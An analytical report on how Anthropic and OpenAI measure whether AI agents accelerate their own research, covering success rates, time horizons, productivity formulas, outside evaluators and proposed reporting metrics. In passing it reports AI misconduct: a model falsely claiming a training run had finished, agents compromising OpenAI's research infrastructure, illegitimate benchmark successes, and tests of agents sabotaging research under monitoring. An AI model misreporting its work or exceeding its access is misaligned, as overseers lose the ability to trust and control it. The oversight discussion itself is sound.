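The records could mislead even an unbiased judge. A researcher may think about a problem for a week and then type a one-sentence request. The record shows a short prompt followed by hours of work by Claude, so Claude appears to have led the task even though the researcher did the hardest part in her head. Conversely, if agents handled some routine job from start to finish, staff might never mention it on Slack, so the absence of AL5 work could partly reflect what people write down.

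Anthropic could check Claude's ratings by having two researchers independently rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. If the researchers agreed with each other 95% of the time but with Claude only 70% of the time, Claude's ratings would be the problem. The scale would be too vague for any judge if the researchers agreed with each other only 70% of the time. Using another company's model would avoid any bias Claude has toward itself, but that model would have to rely on the same incomplete records. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators working within the company monitor the index.

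OpenAI uses a model judge to decide whether its agents succeeded. If the judge reads an agent's account of its work, it may accept a mistaken claim, such as the one Mythos Preview once made at Anthropic that a training run had finished. The judge isn't involved in the research, so it won't see later evidence that the result was wrong.

Some measures need no judge. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare how well their models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text set aside for testing. A program can compute this exactly. On OpenAI's main dataset, the logarithm of the error measure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company's models have now gone below 0.8. This fall shows that the models improved, but not how much of the research agents did, because it would be the same whether people or agents had done the work.

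### Running time and spending

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays equals 24.8 hours of agent running time for each day that a member of its research organization works. One agent running around the clock would produce almost the same figure, so it does not necessarily mean that each researcher has a team of three agents.

Much of that time may involve little work. An agent that watches a training run from one morning to the next logs three workdays, even if it only checks a few graphs every ten minutes. A researcher may also give the same problem to five agents and keep the best answer, which counts five agents' hours toward one result. If a new model does the same job twice as fast, the number of agent-workdays halves with no loss of output, so OpenAI's figure could fall because its agents got better.

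Anthropic counts agents instead of hours. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. If, for illustration, 3,000 people shared them, each would have ten agents running day and night, or 30 agent-workdays per day, about ten times OpenAI's figure. Even then, Anthropic's staff might not delegate ten times as much, because an agent may start several helpers to search files or run tests, and a company that counts each helper separately will report a much larger number than one that counts the group as one agent.

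People can't follow everything the agents do. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, and a researcher with ten agents would have to review 450 an hour to approve every one. Supervising at AL4 must therefore mostly mean looking at plans and results. Software checks the individual actions, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

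OpenAI also reports that its median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day. A few very heavy users could account for much of the 3.1 average, but not for this median. At the $150 an hour that METR used to price expert work in its NanoGPT study, $600 would pay for four hours of a person's time.

But OpenAI's researchers don't pay the bill themselves, so the amount isn't evidence that they get $600 worth of help. The amount also depends on prices, so if OpenAI released a model that cost twice as much to use and did the same work, recorded spending would double.

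The number of experiments per person is closer to research output, but it can also mislead, even apart from the growth in computing power. OpenAI divides by the number of people who actively run experiments, and agents can change who is in that group. If ten people run five experiments each, the average is five. If agents then help ten colleagues who had never run an experiment to run two each, the total rises from 50 to 70, but the average falls to 3.5. The average can therefore understate what agents add. It also doesn't show whether the extra experiments were worth running.

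### OpenAI's research intern

To meet OpenAI's definition of an intern, an agent only has to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could therefore qualify even if a researcher chose the experiment, corrected the agent along the way and interpreted the result.

The claim is plausible, since agents have been able to do some well-defined research tasks for a while. The public test CORE-Bench, for example, checks whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, models went from succeeding at about 20% of these tasks in 2024 to reaching the top of the scale fifteen months later. Rerunning finished code is much easier than running a new experiment that takes days, but it is the kind of job a team might give to an intern.

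The definition doesn't specify a success rate, which makes the claim hard to refute. An agent that completes one in five multi-day tasks and an agent that completes nine in ten can both do "some" of them. A team could leave the more reliable agent alone for several days, but would have to check the other often enough to avoid losing most of a week.

The intern's place on Epoch AI's scale is also unclear. It is at AL3 if a researcher directs it closely, and at AL4 if she gives it a goal and comes back for the result. OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's 26% may therefore describe agents of about the same ability, or OpenAI's intern may be a good collaborator that Anthropic wouldn't count as leading.

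### Success with and without help

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended sessions in May 2026. It counts a session as a success only if nobody had to correct Claude. The AI news site gentic.news reports that the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, so it was about a quarter in November 2025.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a person helped the agent complete it. If agents complete 70 of 100 tasks, and a person steps in during 40 of those 70, the success rate is 70% by OpenAI's method and 30% by Anthropic's.

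More than half of the successes at OpenAI on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of those tasks alone, whatever their overall success rate. Anthropic's figure of 76% is for the most open-ended sessions rather than for long tasks, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better. Finding out why a test sometimes fails is open-ended but might take ten minutes. Converting 300 files to a new format might take a day even though it requires no decisions.

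The success rate a company reports also depends on whether it scores sessions or whole projects, which can span several sessions. If a project takes five sessions, and Claude has a 76% chance of getting through each one without a correction, it has about a 25% chance of getting through the whole project without one.

Interventions are an imperfect sign of whether the agent failed. A researcher may interrupt because she has changed her mind about what she wants. She may also give up on a bad session and do the work herself, and the judge would then have to recognize the failure from a record that contains no correction.

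Staff also choose what to delegate. As they learn what Claude does well, they may stop giving it tasks it tends to fail, which would raise its success rate even if the model stayed the same. Or they may trust it with harder problems, which would hide some of its improvement. A 50-point increase in six months is probably too large to come only from better choices by staff, but how much Claude itself improved is uncertain. To rank the two companies' agents, someone would have to give both the same tasks and count interventions the same way.

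### Tasks of 15 minutes and tasks of three hours

Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that agents working alone succeed 80% of the time only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos Preview is about three hours, twelve times as long.

The difference in models probably doesn't explain this. METR tested Mythos Preview in the spring and OpenAI published its figures in September, so OpenAI's agents were probably running on models at least as new.

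A better explanation is that METR's tasks differ from real work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, one task often depends on others, the goal can change, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. For example, an agent at OpenAI could fail because nobody told it that another team was about to replace the dataset it was using.

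Task length also depends on whose time is used to measure it, since people who know the code work faster than newcomers. If OpenAI's lengths reflect people who know the code and METR's reflect people who don't, that explains part of the twelvefold gap.

Differences in scoring affect the comparison between METR's and OpenAI's results. No researcher watches the agent in METR's tests, so an agent that takes a wrong turn can notice and recover. At OpenAI, a person may step in first, and the agent then no longer counts as having worked alone. METR's automatic scoring can also be too generous. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. At that rate, if an agent appeared to succeed at 50 of 100 such tasks, at most 42 of those successes would be legitimate.

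Naam's figure fits the rest of OpenAI's data. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, roughly as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and *k* sets how steeply success declines. According to Metavert, METR estimates that the best public models in early 2026 succeed 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, which makes *k* about 2/3. If success at OpenAI declines at the same rate, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks will succeed half the time on two-hour tasks and about a third of the time on six-hour tasks. That agrees with OpenAI's finding that agents completed fewer than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

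The calculation also shows how much the choice of success rate matters. The same agents have a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and about two hours at 50%. Comparing Naam's 15 minutes with METR's best-known result for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours" at 50% success, would therefore exaggerate the gap.

Naam's 15 minutes is therefore a reasonable estimate of the longest task that staff can hand over and mostly forget about, but agents can also be useful on longer tasks if checking their work is quick enough. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each have taken her two hours, and they get five right. If she can check each result in half an hour, she spends five hours checking to save ten hours of work. If each check takes an hour and a half, she spends 15 hours checking to save the same ten, and would have been better off without the agents.

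## From faster staff to faster AI progress

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024, and its research staff estimated in March 2026 that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic said its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

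All three statements can be true. Some of the extra code does little for the research, and faster staff still have to share the same computing power. If staff really produce four times as much, research might go 1.3 to 2.3 times as fast. The speedup depends mostly on how much limited computing power slows the work, which nobody has measured well.

### How a fourfold gain shrinks

Part of the explanation is Amdahl's law, the rule behind the earlier example of a researcher whose agents write all her code. If AI makes 40% of the work four times as fast, a ten-week project takes seven weeks, because six weeks of it stay the same and the other four shrink to one. The whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI sped up 80% of the work by the same factor, the project would take four weeks and go 2.5 times as fast.

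The staff's fourfold estimate may not need this correction. Staff who considered all their work already included it, but those who thought mainly of coding did not.

Computing power limits the gain even if the staff are right. Suppose a team tests its ideas by training small models on 1,000 chips. With agents, it can write the code for four times as many experiments, but the chips can't run them all. The team can still benefit by running only the most promising quarter, or by making each experiment smaller. It will learn faster, but probably not four times as fast.

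Economists often model the pace of progress, *P*, with a formula such as *P* = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*), where *L* is the staff's output, *E* is the computing power for experiments, and *a*, which is between 0 and 1, reflects how much the staff's output matters. If *a* is 0.4 and computing power stays fixed, quadrupling the staff's output multiplies the pace of progress by 4^0.4, or about 1.7. If computing power also quadrupled, progress would be four times as fast.

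The 0.4 is only an illustration, but a company's spending can be used to estimate the real value. A company that spends its research budget well will keep hiring until another dollar of salary brings no more progress than another dollar of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that *a* then equals the share of the budget that goes to staff. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. That would put *a* near 0.33, although the estimate dates from before agents did much of the work.

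The next table shows how much the choice of *a* matters, assuming that computing power stays the same. The last column uses the twelvefold gain that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported by October.

| Value of *a* | Staff output needed to double the pace | Pace if staff output is 4 times as high | Pace if it is 12 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | About 40 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
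| 0.33 | 8 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |

Both corrections may be necessary. If AI makes 40% of the staff's work four times as fast, their total output rises by a factor of only 1.4. With *a* at 0.4, the pace of research then rises by about 15%. This happens to match the low end of the 15–20% speedup that Dario Amodei gave in February 2026.

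The formula also assumes that *a* stays the same however fast the staff become. It would probably fall, because a team that can already write more experiments than its chips can run gains little from writing them faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how easily research labor can replace computing power was inconclusive. The best test would be to give teams random amounts of each, but that would be expensive. They suggest instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If a manager said her team would make 1.3 times as much progress with twice the researchers, *a* would be about 0.38 for that team.

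### How Anthropic converts output into progress

Anthropic did its own version of this calculation in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It combined its staff's fourfold estimate with its best estimates of how much progress depends on researchers' output, and concluded that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It said the gain in staff output would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace.

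That would mean a roughly 40-fold gain. If Anthropic's calculation has the same form as the formula above, *a* is about 0.19, and the fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a genuine fourfold speedup of the staff would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies an *a* of 0.4.

In April, this disagreement made little difference to the conclusion, since both estimates were below two. By October it mattered a great deal. A twelvefold gain would less than double the pace of progress by Anthropic's own April conversion, but would raise it well beyond double by Greenblatt's. The twelvefold figure is probably too high, but with *a* at 0.4, a sixfold gain would still double the pace.

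### The threshold of a twofold acceleration

Under Anthropic's safety policy, it counts as "dramatic acceleration" if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that the company makes two years' worth of progress in one. Dangerous abilities could then arrive in half the time, while the people working on safeguards might not work twice as fast.

Whether a model crosses this threshold is a separate question from whether it can replace research staff. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 would do neither. But METR had pointed out in May that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work. If *a* is 0.4, for instance, agents that made every researcher six times as productive would double the pace of progress, even if people still chose every project and checked every result.

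#### Measuring the pace

Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It calculates its own version for its models, using both internal and public benchmarks. The Mythos Preview system card compares how fast this score rose before and after two models. The rate was 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it, about 1.9 times as high. When the record was split one model later, at Opus 4.6, the rate went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than four times as high.

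Moving the split by one model more than doubled the apparent acceleration, because Mythos Preview scored so well and few other models came after the split. This is a good reason to require that an acceleration be "sustained". Suppose the score normally rises by 16 points a year, and a new model arrives after two months with a score 8 points higher. The pace over those two months is 48 points a year, three times the normal rate. If no better model appears in the next two months, the pace over the whole four months is 24 points a year, 1.5 times the normal rate.

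But a company that waits for several more models before deciding that an acceleration is real will find out late. At twice the normal pace, a year's worth of progress would happen during a six-month wait.

The index also covers only what benchmarks test. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may speed up progress first in areas where answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and much less in messier work. The index could then rise twice as fast while other abilities improved at the same rate as before.

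#### Deciding what AI caused

A company can also speed up by hiring more people and buying more chips. With *a* at 0.4, a company that doubled its staff and tripled its computing power would have about 2.5 times its previous research capacity, without any help from AI. The threshold therefore counts only the acceleration that AI caused.

To find the cause of the jump in Mythos Preview's score, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify. It concluded that the advances came from human research and the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

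Interviews are a good way to find out whether an agent came up with a particular idea, but they can easily miss indirect help. For example, a researcher may have had the idea herself while an agent repaired a crashed experiment that would otherwise have taken up her afternoon. AI would then have contributed to the advance, but she and Anthropic might not think to count it.

AI's contribution can also be hidden because research tends to get harder. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort at frontier developers has roughly tripled each year, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so producing a model of a given ability takes a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. In their model, a company needs this growth in effort just to keep improving its algorithms at the same rate. If a company hired fewer people one year and agents made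 up the difference, progress would continue at the usual pace, and a measure of acceleration would show no effect even though AI had prevented a slowdown.

#### From September to November

Anthropic said in September that outside testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its finding. METR (2026) had tried to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The capability tests used five tasks over ten business days. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast a whole company is progressing. METR also said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

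METR estimated in November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. That is so close to the threshold of two that small changes in assumptions determine whether AI's contribution exceeds it. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. But AI was already helping staff in the earlier period. If it had made progress 10% faster then, and caused all of the later increase, the pace would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1, times what it would have been without AI. Ajeya Cotra believes Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but people who accept METR's estimate can still disagree about that.

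### Bottlenecks inside the companies

One bottleneck at Anthropic is human code review. If engineers can carefully review 100 changes a day and agents propose 400, either 300 changes wait, engineers review less carefully, or something else does the reviewing. Claude's automated reviews help with the backlog but still miss too many bugs to replace human reviewers.

Anthropic expects that finding and fixing bottlenecks quickly may become an organization's most important skill. One example is the company's surplus of new ideas. If a team can test ten times as many ideas but its managers can still make only five good decisions a week about which to develop, most of the extra results will go unused.

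OpenAI has published the clearest sign that computing power is scarce. On August 7, 2026, it restricted work on its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments with those models fell by 59%. OpenAI found that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. This suggests that researchers had other uses for the chips, but it doesn't show how valuable those uses were, since a team may run a mediocre experiment on an idle chip that the company has already paid for.

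Coding agents now compete with experiments for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A 100-fold rise means the share started at 1% or less, but even a start of 0.2% would put it at 20% now. The agents that make staff faster may therefore leave less computing power for the experiments those staff want to run.

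Safety rules can also slow AI progress. After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, fell sharply while teams adapted, a delay that more productive staff or more chips would not have prevented.

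### Whether agents can remove the bottlenecks

People who expect research to speed up a great deal reply that AI can take over whatever is holding up the work. This has happened at OpenAI, where researchers used to wait for colleagues to help with failing experiments and now often ask an agent. Agents are also taking over code review at Anthropic. In both cases, the bottleneck was human time spent on a fairly well-defined task, the sort of bottleneck agents are best at removing.

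Agents can help staff get more out of existing chips, even though agents can't manufacture new ones. If an agent makes an experiment run twice as fast, the company can run two in the time one used to take, as though it had bought more chips. Agents may also help with a shortage of good training data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents could design some of the practice environments in which later models learn.

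Such gains can run out, though. A program that already uses a chip at half its capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress can also stall if agents improve only one part of a system. Suppose training a model takes 50 hours of one process and 50 of another, and agents can speed up only the second. Making it ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but no further speedup can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of fast progress that ends unless AI also starts to help with the other part.

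Automating a bottleneck also takes time, and OpenAI expects the remaining ones to be the hardest to automate. A company could keep getting faster this way for years, but each step would depend on agents learning to do something they couldn't do before.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even a doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain. If agents made staff four times as productive and then stopped improving, research would speed up at first, then drift back to its earlier pace because research keeps getting harder. With *a* at 0.4 and research getting harder at the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume, the company would end up, and stay, about six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It could keep the higher pace only if the staff's productivity gains kept growing.

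In the long run, the more important question is therefore whether better AI speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no staff or computing power. They distinguish it from automation. AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down if each discovery made the next one much harder to find.

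Their rough estimate again uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a new model scores one point higher than the last and using it makes research 15% more productive, the company's algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient. That is enough to raise the next model's score by another point, which keeps the loop going. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

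Cunningham and his co-authors then estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff said, it rose by about 9% per point. At that rate, one extra point leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6 points, which leads to another of about a third of a point, and so on. The gains keep shrinking and add up to a little over two points in total.

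By this calculation, the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two to sustain itself, well below Ramez Naam's estimate of five to ten. But the 9% figure assumes that research as a whole became four times as productive, while the survey covered only staff output. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain for research is usually smaller, and that the fourfold figure itself is very likely too high. If *a* is 0.4, a fourfold gain for staff raises research productivity by only about 3.5% per point, and the loop would need to be more than four times as strong, which is close to the lower end of Naam's range.

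The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it relies on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The same authors also list an estimate of ten times a year, which covers the whole process of building a model. If the higher estimate is right and the other numbers stay the same, the return on research is about twice what they assumed, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. If research effort has also been growing faster than they assumed, as the rapid spread of coding agents suggests, the return is lower and the threshold rises again.

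The paper concludes that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it is getting stronger. The 9% average covers two years, starting when AI gave engineers little or no help, so the most recent models have probably added more per point than the earlier ones. This is better evidence that the feedback is getting stronger than that it can't yet sustain itself, because the latest gains could be above the threshold even if the two-year average is below it.

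The calculation also leaves out the effect of money. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to train still better models. This loop is slower than the one that runs through research, but the two add together, so including it would show stronger feedback overall.

Companies may also need more computing power to benefit from the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that recent algorithmic improvements have helped the largest training runs more than small ones, with efficiency growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 at small scale. If that continues, agents could discover better methods faster than a company can build the data centers to use them. But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Agents at a company short of chips might look for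 different methods.

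## Who can check the figures

Outsiders can check Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures only as far as the companies let them. METR has come closest to checking the figures, with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published report. OpenAI has given four outside groups access, but their announced assignments concern how its models behave, not how much work its agents do.

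### Reasons to report high or low figures

High figures help a company sell coding agents and raise money. Anthropic planned to go public in late November 2026, in what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But a company benefits from low figures when it has to decide whether its models have crossed a safety threshold, because crossing it calls for stronger safeguards, which cost money and may delay a release.

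Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came very close to such a threshold. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

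Anthropic's public wording fits a speedup of 1.97, but it would fit 1.2 equally well, so readers couldn't tell how close the company was. The data were also too imprecise to show this. Infobae reports that METR later estimated progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The companies sometimes publish figures and caveats that make their agents look less impressive. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. A low figure may have suited Anthropic in a system card, so caveats that weaken a company's sales pitch are better evidence of candor. For instance, Anthropic warned that its eightfold increase in merged code overstates the gain, and OpenAI disclosed how often its agents need help.

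A company can honestly describe every figure it publishes and still mislead readers by leaving others out. Suppose it tracks 20 measures, of which 12 rise sharply and eight stay flat. If it publishes only the 12, each with careful caveats, readers will overestimate how much agents have changed its research.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone recomputing Anthropic's 26% would need the task records, the rule for sampling them, the judge's instructions and the weight of each category. The records include staff's Slack messages, which no company is likely to publish. OpenAI's success rates similarly come from private sessions between its staff and their agents.

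Companies could easily publish their survey questions. Anthropic released the questionnaire for its August 2025 survey, but not the one for its February 2026 survey about replacing junior researchers. The flaws in that survey's wording became public only because Anthropic had shown METR the questions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to see this information and publish their conclusions.

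METR's November assessment is the fullest example so far. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, surveys by team, counts of code, spending on agents and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. METR also held about 15 interviews. Its full report was about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

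Even an evaluator with full access has more records than people can read, so outsiders who check a company's model judge may need a model judge of their own. When three outside researchers investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, they spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the analysis these agents produced often lacked key details, was wrong or was overconfident.

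### METR's review of the February risk report

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows in more detail how an outside check works. The review began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, the staff survey questions, and details of the follow-up conversations. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

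METR also used material from a previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report. In correspondence, Anthropic shared examples of mistakes Claude Opus 4.6 had made.

METR thought the additional information it got through this access was meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, though not enough on its own. It also learned that one of the 16 survey answers was missing, which Anthropic had failed to mention in its summary.

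METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. The process took 52 days. By the end, Anthropic's staff were already using a more capable model that the review didn't cover.

METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information before publication. METR could have disclosed any redactions, but Anthropic made none. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. In future reviews, METR wants to allow redactions but not vetoes.

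A veto can hide criticism completely if readers don't know that a review exists. Anthropic let METR say publicly that this review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR also called the company's evidence inadequate, which suggests that the veto didn't soften its criticism much. Anthropic didn't redact the review, but it heavily redacted the November assessment, probably because METR had by then seen much more sensitive data.

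METR expected Anthropic to state in the risk report that a participant had never directly answered the key question, and to add the word "modest" to the report's description of the tool improvements that staff could assume. METR dropped both complaints from its updated review before Anthropic had made the changes, and it's unclear whether the company ever made them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

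In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Reuters reported in October that both companies had then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

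OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each group will examine. Two of the groups have published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
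|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | More limited access, and Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work |
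| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Problems that arise during training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Even METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The team can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

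OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, points out that the company can choose which staff Apollo Research speaks to and often approves the members of the evaluators' teams. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but says the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

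Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Without that access, they couldn't rebuild an index like Anthropic's, which depends partly on internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

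Staff also have to feel free to talk. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the three said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

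Money can compromise evaluators too. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such business ties. An evaluator that takes no money still needs the company's permission to evaluate its systems again, which could make it reluctant to publish harsh findings.

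### Reporting requirements and common metrics

OpenAI wants a law requiring developers to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. The US government has so far relied on a voluntary accord, under which leading AI companies agreed in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord doesn't set a common way to measure automated research, and companies can stop publishing a figure whenever it becomes awkward.

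Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026 that companies, governments and outside researchers could use.

| Metric | What it records |
|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | How well AI does at tasks such as reproducing papers and choosing ideas |
| 2. Comparisons with people | How agents, people and mixed teams do on the same tasks |
| 3. Tests of oversight | How often a company's safeguards catch an agent told to sabotage research |
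| 4. Misalignment tests | How prone models are to behavior such as sabotage and cheating |
| 5. Computing efficiency | How much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same score |
| 6. Staff surveys | How staff use AI and how much they think it helps |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research priorities, training runs and releases |
| 8. Researchers' time | How staff divide their hours, according to tracking software |
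| 9. Defects | The share of AI-made work with faults, by how closely people checked it |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research |
| 11. Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| 12. Use of computing power | How a company divides it among research activities |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending |
| 14. Permissions | What agents may do with and without human approval |

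Anthropic and OpenAI already publish versions of several of these metrics, such as research tests and staff surveys. The metric on high-stakes decisions would add more, because choosing what to research leaves few records. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying the people involved each time a company makes such a decision, while they still remember what part AI played.

The capital share would also help estimate how much progress speeds up when staff work faster. If a company spends 80% of its research budget on computing power and 20% on staff, and divides the money well, *a* in the earlier formula is about 0.2. A rising capital share can also be a sign of automation, but the share would rise too if chips became more expensive. Spending on computing power includes agents that do work staff used to do, so companies would need to report spending on agents separately from spending on experiments.

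Chan and colleagues think companies could start with headcount, computing power and capital share, which are fairly easy to collect. Finding defects in past work would take much more effort. They suggest that governments develop confidential reporting for four of the more sensitive metrics: high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing power and capital share. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources.

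### A minimum standard for a comparable figure

Even if two companies use the same metric, readers may not be able to compare their figures. Comparable figures need at least a fixed definition, a stated denominator, a random sample of work, human graders for part of the sample, and a method that stays the same over time.

The definition of the share of tasks that agents complete without help would have to specify what counts as a task, as success and as help. Otherwise, OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods would give very different results for the same agents. The denominator should include tasks that staff abandoned or finished themselves. The definition of AI's share of code should specify whether one-off scripts count, since Anthropic's figure could be 80% or 90% depending on whether they are included.

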